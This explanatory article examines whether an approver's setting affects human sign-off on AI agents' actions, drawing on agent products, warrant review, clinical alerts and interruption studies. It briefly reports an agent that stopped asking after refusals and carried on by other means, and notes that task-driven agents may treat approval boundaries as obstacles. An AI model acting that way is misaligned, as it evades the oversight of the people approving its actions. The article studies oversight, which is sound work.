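# Does the approver's setting change the quality of human sign-off on AI actions?

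## How AI agents ask people for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so the companies that build agents make them pause at certain points and ask a person to allow or refuse a stated action. The agent's message is an approval request, the person who answers it is the approver, and a decision to allow the action is a sign-off. Approval requests are most familiar from coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, but agents that operate a web browser or a user's email send them too.

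The same approval request can reach someone at a desk with the project open, on a phone between meetings, or in bed at three in the morning. These settings may or may not affect the quality of the decision. Following a single request helps show where they could.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to reorganise how the shop stores customer addresses. The agent writes the new code and a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. This migration copies the addresses into a new table, then deletes the old column. It works on a test copy. The agent's next step is to run it on the production database, the live one that holds real customers' records.

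The AI model inside the agent cannot run anything itself. It produces text that names a tool and the input for it, and an ordinary program on the developer's machine carries out the instruction. Approval happens after the model produces the instruction and before the program runs it.

Before running the command, the program checks it against a set of rules. The AI company Anthropic documents the order of these checks for "auto mode" in its coding agent, Claude Code, where the first matching check decides the outcome. If the user or employer has written a rule that allows, denies or requires approval for this kind of command, that rule normally applies. Reading files and editing inside the project folder mostly go ahead without approval. Nearly everything else goes to a second AI model, the classifier, which reviews the action in the person's place. The classifier blocks production migrations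 by default, so here the agent gets a refusal and the developer gets a notification, with the option of approving a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the program goes back to prompting the person for approval.

Claude Code's manual mode has no classifier, so a migration triggers an approval request immediately. The request appears in the window where the developer is working. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, turning on remote control also sends requests to the developer's phone, and the first answer from either screen counts.

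An approver may see only a one-line command that runs a numbered migration on a named database. The dangerous step, deleting a column, is inside the script. A careful approver would open the script, check for a recent backup, and ask whether the column has to be deleted now, but the program requires only a keypress. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle approval requests. Among the respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so the true level of care is probably lower.

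If the developer approves, the program runs the migration and passes the result back to the agent. Some systems let people do more than approve or reject an action. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the company LangChain that also lets the approver edit the action, and an Amazon service that hands control back to a person who needs to change the action's details.

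A refusal stops the command, but the agent will often try another way to finish its task. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. In the shop's case, the agent might try to delete the same column through the shop's administration code. Refusing a command doesn't show whether the approver objects to that command or to the whole idea.

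When nobody answers an approval request, the task stalls. GitHub gives this as a reason for letting people approve from another device. Approvers also know this, which puts a small but steady pressure on them to say yes.

### Forms of oversight

Approving individual actions is one of several ways to supervise an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers supervised agents before, during and after the work, and put much of their effort into supervision before the work began.

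**Approving a plan.** The agent writes out what it intends to do, and the person accepts the plan or sends it back. In Claude Code, the answer also determines how much the developer will be asked to approve later. The developer can accept the plan and continue in auto mode, accept it and approve each edit by hand, or keep planning. A developer who accepts "restructure address storage" and continues in auto mode has allowed most of the later steps with one keypress.

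Users reject plans far more often than single actions. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, relays Anthropic's figures that users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) puts the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The gap may be partly because people read plans and click through prompts, but a plan is a draft, and users often reject one just because they want part of it changed. The 39% figure also doesn't measure how many bad plans users accepted. And an agent can depart from its plan. Several developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged finished work by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

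**Setting standing rules.** The person decides in advance about a whole class of actions. The shop's developer could write a rule that denies every migration on the production database, and Claude Code would apply it in every mode. An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", is weaker. Anthropic warns that the classifier finds it by re-reading the conversation, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long session. OpenAI offers a simple version for apps connected to ChatGPT, where the user can have ChatGPT always ask or let it read without asking.

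**Watching live.** The person follows the agent's work as it happens and steps in when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this to be rare, and suggest that developers who split work into small pieces see little need for it because each piece finishes quickly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The two studies are compatible, since being ready to step in takes much less attention than watching steadily. A product can also require supervision. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's browser agent Operator, which had a "watch mode" that required users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

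The developers in the Microsoft study talked most about **reviewing afterwards**. It suits code well because a developer can read the changes and discard them before they reach customers. It is a poor fit for the migration, because once the old column is gone, a reviewer can identify what was lost but can restore it only from a backup.

Developers can write rules, discuss plans and review finished work more or less when it suits them, but a request to approve a single action arrives when the agent reaches that action, wherever the approver happens to be. The approver's circumstances therefore matter most for single-action requests, which are also the ones used to approve irreversible steps.

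### What the main products offered in late 2026

During 2026, several agent developers moved much of the routine approving from people to AI models. According to Vonk, new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's paid plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, a change Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Manual mode remains available and is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser also has a manual mode in which, according to Anthropic, it pauses for approval before each action.

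OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and networks the agent can access. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. With the usual settings, Codex works freely inside the project folder but asks before using the network, so it would ask before migrating a remote production database. Requests go to the user unless the user has chosen to send them to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer refuses actions it rates as critical risk and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

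OpenAI says it keeps the reviewer separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. But the company has not made the reviewer its standard recommendation. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions") advises starting most tasks in the mode that asks a person.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro gained a similar feature on 10 November. A model now approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it is unsure (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Giri and Raina also give a rare count of how often an agent asks for permission. In one sample week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned the requests off from the start.

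If a model answers the easy approval requests, fewer will reach a person, and those will be harder on average. The approver is also more likely to be doing something else when a request arrives, since there is less reason to sit and wait.

### The setting and its five parts

The setting is the conditions in which the approver decides: what device they use, where they are, what other work they have, how much time they are allowed, and how tired they are. Each could affect the decision about the migration in a different way.

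The approver's device affects how much they can see. A large monitor can show the command, the script and the agent's recent work side by side, while a phone may show only the command. Where the approver is also affects whom and what they can consult. A developer in the office can ask the colleague who looks after the database. On a train, the developer may have neither that colleague nor a connection to the company's systems, and other people are talking nearby.

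Other work takes an approver's attention away from the request. Someone who has spent the last hour on a budget has to remember what the agent was doing and why the old column existed. A deadline, an expiring request or a waiting customer limits how much the approver can check. A tired approver may fail to notice that the copying step skips some records, even with the whole script on screen and plenty of time.

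All five involve the approver's wish to be done. Signing off usually ends the interruption, while refusing tends to prolong it, because the approver has to explain the objection, the agent tries something else, and another request arrives. A setting that makes people want to finish quickly should therefore push them towards approving, though not in every case. An engineer woken at night who cannot check the script might refuse everything until morning, which keeps the database safe but delays any urgent repair.

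Practitioners say their setting affects them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, with three hours left before a delivery, described reading nothing and just testing the result. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush. These self-reports are evidence that people look less closely under pressure, but they don't show whether people also let more harmful actions through. Testing that would require requests with known right answers.

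The parts of an approver's setting also tend to occur together. An engineer woken at three in the morning is tired, on a phone, at home and short of time, so if they make a bad decision, it is hard to know which of the four caused it.

### Why other fields serve as evidence

Approving AI agents' actions is new, but people in other occupations have been answering urgent or repetitive requests for much longer, and their work is only partly similar.

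| | Who chose the action | What the message asks for | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approval request | The agent | Leave to act | The agent waits |
| Clinical alert | The clinician who reads it | A second thought | The order usually waits |
| Warrant application | A police officer | Leave to search | The search normally does not happen |
| Page to an engineer | Nobody yet | Attention to a fault | The fault continues, and the page may go to someone else |

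A clinical alert appears when, for example, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert by carrying on. Alerts are useful evidence on interruption and repetition, but the clinician has already chosen the action and usually knows the patient, whereas the approver of a migration did not choose it and may never have thought about it before the request appeared. Clinicians may also have good reasons for an override that the software doesn't account for, so a high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor.

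Too much trust in the software also affects the two differently, leading a doctor to accept the alert and drop a sound prescription but an approver to let the migration run. But habituation, the decline in attention to a message that someone has seen many times, makes both more likely to let the action proceed, because that is the quickest way to clear the screen.

A warrant application is a closer match to an agent's request for approval. A US police officer who wants to search a house sets out the facts in a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether they amount to probable cause, the legal standard for a search. Like the approver, the judge did not propose the action and knows little beyond what the requester chose to write down. Some judges also review applications at night and from home. But the judge applies a legal standard and has no stake in the search, whereas the approver has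 usually set the agent's task and wants it finished. Approvers can also face more frequent requests than judges do, and one practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A page is an automatic message that tells an engineer about a fault, often when the engineer is on call, meaning off site or off duty but obliged to answer urgent requests. A page contains no proposal to approve, so the engineer has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. This is harder than judging someone else's suggestion and leaves less room for careless approval. Pages and agent approvals do share a setting, in which someone answers on a phone, with broken sleep, while a system is failing. Trading is less similar to agent approval than paging is, because investors choose their own trades. But the same person may trade on a phone one day and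 a computer the next, so researchers can study the effect of the device separately.

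## Judging whether a sign-off was any good

An approver can err by allowing a harmful action or by refusing a harmless one, which is called a false refusal. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses.

Both the detection rate and the false-refusal rate matter, because an approver can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything, which makes the agent useless, or on the second by approving everything. Looking at both also helps to explain how a setting affects approvers. Suppose an engineer refuses more harmful requests at night than by day, but also many more harmless ones. The engineer has become more cautious, and may be no better at telling the two apart.

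"Harmful" here has to be judged by what the approver could have found out before answering. If a developer checks the script and the backup, approves a sound migration, and a disk then fails halfway through, the data loss doesn't make it a bad sign-off. Approving without checking is careless even if nothing goes wrong.

### Why the approval rate reveals so little

The approval rate is easy to collect because the software can log every answer. Anthropic's figures of 93% and 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts are approval rates. The approval rate is a poor measure of missed harm, as an invented example shows.

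An agent sends 1,000 approval requests, of which 20 are harmful. The approver refuses 3% of the 980 harmless ones whatever the setting. In a good setting the approver detects 80% of the harmful requests, and in a bad one only 50%.

| | Good setting | Bad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 16 | 10 |
| Harmful requests approved | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 29 | about 29 |
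| Harmless requests approved | about 951 | about 951 |
| Approval rate | about 95.5% | about 96.1% |

Missed harms rise from 4 to 10, while the approval rate moves by 0.6 of a percentage point. The general relation is:

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false refusal rate and d is the detection rate. A fall in detection therefore raises the approval rate by the size of that fall multiplied by h. Here that is 30 points times 2%, or 0.6 of a point. The rarer the harmful requests, the less the approval rate responds when people stop catching them.

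Other changes could produce the same small rise. If the approver's false refusal rate fell from 3% to 2.4%, the approval rate would also reach 96.1%, with no extra harm. If a better agent sent 10 harmful requests instead of 20, the same approver would approve 96.2% of requests. Chance alone typically moves the approval rate by about half a point from one batch of 1,000 to the next.

Counting the sign-offs that turned out well doesn't help much either. In the example, 99.6% of sign-offs are correct in the good setting and 99.0% in the bad one, because nearly everything the agent asks for is harmless. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, including those the approver let through. Teams can do this with seeded requests, which are test requests with a known right answer, mixed in with real ones and blocked from taking effect. Most records of real decisions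 don't include any comparable test.

### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's electronic warrant system keeps unusually precise records of sign-offs, but it doesn't record what the correct decision was in each case. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that police officers submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed them.

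These judges work in conditions similar to those of many approvers. Each district typically has one judge on call, for a shift of a week to a month. The judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders, bail decisions and other urgent matters, some late at night. When an officer submits an application, the system notifies the judge by email, pager or text message. The judge logs on and opens the document, which starts a clock. The clock stops when the judge either refuses the application and gives a reason, or approves it and submits a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in. Approving takes less work than refusing, as it does with an agent's request.

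The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took less than 57 seconds. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% after officers resubmitted some that had failed.

Refusals took longer than approvals, with a median of 6:54 against 2:50, although a refusal could in principle be quicker because one missing element is enough to justify it. This fits de Figueiredo and colleagues' interpretation that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. But a judge who refuses also has to write a reason, and borderline applications probably take longer whatever the decision, so the gap alone doesn't prove that judges skimmed the applications they approved.

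The length of the applications gives a rough test of whether judges read them in full. The median approved application was 979 words, or about four minutes' reading at 238 words a minute, an average for adults reading non-fiction. Judges probably read legal documents faster, and they can skip standard wording and the officer's qualifications, but longer applications should still take longer. The correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was no higher when the researchers counted only the words that set out the facts. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, lead author Miguel de Figueiredo says the weak correlation "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

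The study's regression, however, suggests that judges do spend more time on longer applications. Once the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the type of warrant, the district and the time, every 600 extra words went with about one more minute of review. A simple correlation can miss such a link when judges differ greatly in speed and a few reviews stay open for hours (one approval took 43 hours). But 600 words a minute is roughly the speed at which people scan a page for particular words, so the judges may still have been skimming.

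Judges and academics who saw early results suggested innocent explanations for the speed, and the researchers tested several. Applications to take blood from suspected drunk drivers are short and formulaic, and judges approved them in a median of 1:58. Leaving them out raises the median for approvals only to 3:11. Leaving out resubmitted applications adds three seconds to the median, and leaving out near-duplicates slightly lowers it.

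The researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds, though they give no count. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and a judge allowed them to take DNA from both people in the car, although the application never connected the gun to a need for DNA. The researchers also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time no-knock raid on an application with nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that named no owner or address and authorised police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a broken screen protector. The iPhone warrant was probably harmless, but a judge who read it carefully would have noticed the missing details.

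These examples prove that errors got through, but not how often. Nobody knows which of the 33,465 applications fell short of probable cause, so nobody can calculate what share of those the judges caught. Judges refused about 7% of the first applications they decided. They caught everything if those were the only ones that fell short, but about a third at best if 20% did. The state doesn't keep the text of refused applications, so the researchers couldn't check for false refusals or compare what judges refused with what they approved.

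The differences between judges are more informative than the averages. Within a single district, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, and some judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on who is on call. These gaps may exaggerate how much judges differ in strictness, though, because police officers told the researchers that they sometimes hold an application until a more favourable judge comes on shift. The records also don't name the judge who refused an application, so de Figueiredo and colleagues inferred who it was from the shift pattern.

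Judges spent about 13 seconds less per approval for each extra year on the bench, after controls. This could be due to skill or habituation, and the researchers add that senior judges may be able to choose shifts with simpler applications.

The study offers little evidence about the effect of the setting itself. The researchers controlled for time of day in four six-hour blocks but didn't report whether judges were quicker or more lenient at night. The timestamps don't show where the judge was or what device the judge used. The researchers also didn't compare these judges with others reviewing applications in person over the same period. The closest comparison is a 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and others, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite. Its observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. A hearing where the officer can answer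 questions differs from reading a document alone, but quick review clearly predates the electronic system.

Utah's judiciary rejects the findings. In a statement reported in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. It also said that its own data show judges spending about 12 minutes on each warrant on average. The statement doesn't specify the inaccuracies, so it is hard to judge how much they matter. The 12-minute average conflicts less with the study's three minutes than it seems to, because the study's figure is a median and a few very long reviews pull an average well above it. The researchers' own average was 9 minutes 3 seconds after they removed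 17 extreme cases. Both sides could be nearly right about the times and still disagree about whether the judges read carefully.

### Why an override is not an error

Reviewers can use a patient's chart to judge whether a clinician was right to override an alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) gathered 23 studies of warnings in prescribing software in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts across the studies. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked the overrides against the chart and published guidelines. Agreement between reviewers was high in the studies that reported it.

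Many of the overrides were sound. For drug-allergy alerts, reviewers judged between 83% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and clinicians often explained that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. The share of appropriate overrides varied much more for alerts about drug interactions (0% to 84%) and kidney function (12% to 87.5%).

The override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

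The absence of harm also doesn't show that a sign-off was good, because a bad decision often has no recorded ill effect. In an intensive-care study of dose alerts, adverse drug events followed 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 of every 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides were nearly four times as risky, but about 95 in 100 led to no recorded harm. At that rate, a clinician could make ten bad overrides in a row and more likely than not see no harm from any of them. Similarly, an approver may sign off carelessly for months without an accident.

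Chart review has its own weaknesses. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons physicians gave for an override, but Poly and colleagues warn that nobody had confirmed the monitoring took place. Reviewers also depend on what the chart contains.

The share of appropriate overrides is also easy to mistake for a detection rate. Suppose clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts, and reviewers judge 72 of those overrides (80%) appropriate. The clinicians should have heeded the other 18 alerts. Even if all 10 alerts they did heed were sound, they heeded only 10 of the 28 they should have, or 36%. Someone auditing an agent's approvals would face the same problem if they checked the sign-offs but not the refusals.

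### Programmers supervising an agent with planted defects

Researchers can plant errors themselves so that they know the correct answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch measured their heart activity and breathing.

In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, the code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. In one of these, the agent had to add up each customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could find this by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the total wasn't zero. The instructions had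 warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers separate three things that people often treat as one:

| Kind of oversight | What it covers | Result on silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check | At least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of 71 cases |
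| Effective | Whether they found and fixed the defect | 28 of 71 cases (39%) |

Effective oversight is the measure closest to a detection rate, but it is stricter because these participants also had to repair the code, while an approver only has to refuse a bad action. Four times, someone recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Counting those cases would raise the figure to 45%.

Participants did extra checking in 65 cases, but only 28 cases ended with a fix. This gap is the most useful result for anyone designing an approval step. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they checked for a plausible problem with that particular task, and 35 of these cases produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence on the screen and misread it. A log showing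 that the approver opened the file and ran a test would have looked reassuring in most of the failures.

Participants who missed the defect were nearly as confident as those who fixed it, so confidence was almost useless as a warning. Seeing their results after the first three tasks didn't change this significantly. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better indicator. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking nearly a point more thorough, on average, for the one they caught. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than those who gave low ratings, so the ratings can't be used to rank approvers.

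Time was a clearer signal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair, so the figures don't show that an extra five minutes would have led the others to fix the defect. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. In the eye-tracking data for the whole group, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often, but this pattern did not hold when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person. The heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure.

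Nearly half the respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, which is evidence of perceived oversight. Utah's timestamps record behaviour, but neither source measures how many bad requests people stopped.

The 39% figure won't necessarily hold for other work. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of the defects in a task about overlapping class times. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after practising and seeing their results. Python beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

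The task also differs from answering an approval request. Participants reviewed finished code in a laboratory and decided when to hand it over, whereas an approver judges an action before it happens, often with much less information. The researchers didn't vary the setting, so the experiment can't show how a phone or a tight deadline would affect detection. They also don't report how often participants rejected or damaged correct code, so the false refusal rate is unknown.

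Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may make people check more carefully, and a single success may be enough to undo that. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

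## Requests that interrupt other work

The programmers in that experiment only had to supervise the agent. Most approvers have other work, and requests interrupt it.

Suppose the online shop's developer leaves the agent to prepare the database migration and starts looking for a bug in the checkout page. The developer suspects that one function rounds tax wrongly and is keeping two figures in mind to compare. Then the agent asks to run the migration. To answer well, the developer has to stop working on the bug, recall what the migration is for and what else uses the old column, decide, and then resume work on the bug where they left off.

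Dropping the bug is hard because the developer may forget the two figures. If the developer tries to remember them while reading the request, the two tasks compete, which psychologists call dual-task interference. One explanation is that people have limited mental capacity and divide it between the tasks. Another is that some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done badly. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, add that people who expect to return to their original task may put less effort into the interrupting one.

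An interruption can cause mistakes in the approval decision. The developer may forget that last night's backup failed, or approve quickly to keep the two figures in mind. The developer may also make mistakes in the resumed work, such as skipping a step after returning to the tax bug. Most research on interruptions has measured the resumed work, but people designing an approval step mainly need to know about the decision.

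### Security warnings during a task and after it

To test the decision directly, Jenkins and colleagues taught 24 people which browser-extension permissions were malicious and which were acceptable, and made them repeat a quiz until they got every answer right. Each person then lay in a brain scanner and accepted or rejected 54 permission warnings, with about seven seconds for each. A third of the warnings came while the person was holding a seven-digit code in memory, a third came just after the person had picked the code out of a list, and the rest came with no memory task.

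Participants answered 22.9% of the warnings wrongly while holding the code in memory, 8.8% just after the memory task and 7.4% with no memory task. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so waiting a few seconds for the task to end prevented nearly all of the extra mistakes. Everyone had just passed the quiz, which suggests that these mistakes came from not recalling the rules in time. Consistent with this, the scans showed that a brain region involved in recalling facts was less active when a warning came mid-task. The people with the largest drop tended to make the most extra mistakes, although 24 people is a small sample for this comparison.

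The paper gives a single error rate, so it's unclear whether people approved more malicious permissions or refused more harmless ones. Silently rehearsing seven digits is also an unusually pure memory task, whereas the shop's developer could write down the two tax figures instead of remembering them.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers paid 856 people online to watch a short video, summarise it on another website and copy a confirmation code to a payment page. At one of nine moments, each person saw a single message from Google's Chrome browser asking for permission to remove unwanted software.

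| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for a file to process | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| On opening the first page | 45% |
| On moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

The researchers counted a message as ignored only if the person clicked neither of its buttons, so even a thoughtless click on "Dismiss" counted as a response. These figures therefore measure whether people attended to the message, not whether they decided well. But among people who responded, those who saw the message at a pause moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign that they were reading.

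An approval request is harder to ignore than the Chrome message, so the same lack of attention could turn into careless sign-offs instead.

People who were waiting for something ignored the message about half as often as people who were between tasks. Someone who has just finished a video may already be moving on to the next step, so their attention isn't necessarily free. An approver who is waiting for the agent is probably in the best position to answer its request.

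### Alerts on a London ward round

Both of those experiments used tasks the researchers had invented. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed real prescribing on three cardiac wards of a London teaching hospital. Two pharmacy students followed 18 health professionals for five weekdays on each ward and noted what the prescribers did with each alert. Some alerts came during the ward round, when senior doctors go from bed to bed making decisions and a junior doctor or nurse enters the prescriptions. Others came outside the round, mostly in the doctors' office.

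| Alert | Overridden on rounds | Overridden off rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the patient's risk of a blood clot | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Review the patient's antibiotics | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Both alerts together | 45 of 56 (80%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |

(The paper's abstract gives a total of 199 alerts, 69% of them overridden. The tables add up to 119 alerts and 65%.)

The gap is clear for the blood-clot alert (p = 0.0003), but the 17-point gap for the antibiotic alert could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The study included only 85 antibiotic alerts, too few to rule out a real but smaller difference.

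Bell and colleagues explain the contrast by how each alert fitted into the day's work. Doctors normally reviewed medicines on the round, so they were already discussing them when the antibiotic reminder appeared. Junior doctors filled in the clot assessment form in the afternoon, but on the round its alert appeared whenever they tried to prescribe something, and they didn't have time to complete the form before the group moved to the next bed. On this account, the alert was a problem because doctors couldn't act on it at that moment, not because of where they were.

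Prescribers who overrode alerts during rounds may often have been putting them off rather than rejecting them. The researchers didn't judge whether any of the overrides were appropriate, so the 80% isn't an error rate. The sample is also small, and a few people account for many of the alerts. None of the nurses overrode an alert, but the difference between rounds and other times remained significant after the researchers allowed for prescriber type.

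A doctor who puts off the clot form gets another reminder with the next prescription, but when an approver approves a migration intending to check the backup afterwards, the command runs before the check. An approval step that interrupts people when they can't do the checking is therefore more dangerous than a badly timed clinical alert, unless it lets them easily postpone the answer.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described the same clash of goals. They said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart. One doctor said of a reminder to update a resuscitation plan, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal".

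### Mistakes in the work resumed

One of the London doctors described forgetting to select the override option on one clot alert while entering a long list of drugs. The system didn't save that prescription, and the doctor found out only when a colleague asked why the patient had no potassium replacement.

*Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018) measured prescribing errors in a Sydney emergency department. Observers shadowed 36 physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who didn't know when the interruptions had occurred checked the 239 medication orders that 28 of the physicians wrote. The physicians were interrupted 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. Interruptions were associated with 2.8 times the rate of clinical errors, such as choosing a drug that is unsafe for a patient with Parkinson's disease,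 but with no measurable difference in the rate of procedural errors, such as using an unapproved abbreviation (rate ratio 1.08).

The researchers suggest that choosing a drug takes thought, while writing it in the correct form is close to automatic. If so, interruptions most impair the part of the job that needs judgement. But the clinical result is based on only 27 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.5 times the uninterrupted rate. The interruptions were also not randomly assigned, so difficult patients may have produced both more interruptions and more errors, though the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and considered how busy the department was. Physicians who scored higher on a test of working memory made fewer errors of both kinds, as expected under the dual-task explanation.

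A radiology study by Balint and colleagues (2014) had a similar result and a similar weakness. The study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* (2016), compared phone logs with mistakes by residents, who are doctors in specialist training. According to AuntMinnie's *Hold the phone*, a single resident covered the children's radiology reading room from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., and the researchers logged every call on its nine phone extensions for 13 months. Each morning a senior radiologist checked the resident's preliminary reports.

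The senior radiologists found 51 major discrepancies, 39 of which had the details and time stamps needed for comparison with the phone logs. Shifts with a major discrepancy had slightly more calls than shifts without one (48.6 against 44.0), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the hour before a faulty report, which averaged 4.23 calls, compared with 3.24 an hour on shifts without a discrepancy. Each extra call was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of a mistake. However, calls probably cluster in the same hours as scans, and a resident with more scans to read has more chances to get one wrong. The study can't separate the effect of the calls from the effect of a busy hour.

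Approvers can also be interrupted during the review itself, for example by a phone call while they are checking a migration script. *The impact of interruptions on chest radiograph interpretation* found that interruptions made radiologists more inclined to call an X-ray normal. Their accuracy fell on X-rays with subtle abnormalities and rose on normal ones. The same shift in an approver would lower both the detection rate and the false refusal rate. Approvals would go up and complaints about needless refusals would go down, so a manager might think the process had improved.

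According to Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, an earlier study by Westbrook's group found that emergency doctors spent less time on interrupted tasks and sometimes never returned to them. An approver who starts checking a script, takes a call and comes back to a waiting prompt might likewise leave the check unfinished, assuming it is complete.

People catch many of their own mistakes. In *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, interruptions were associated with more errors and near errors in nurses' record-keeping, but the nurses could correct 68% of the errors themselves. An approver who notices a mistake after an irreversible sign-off can't correct it.

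### Interruptions that did no measurable harm

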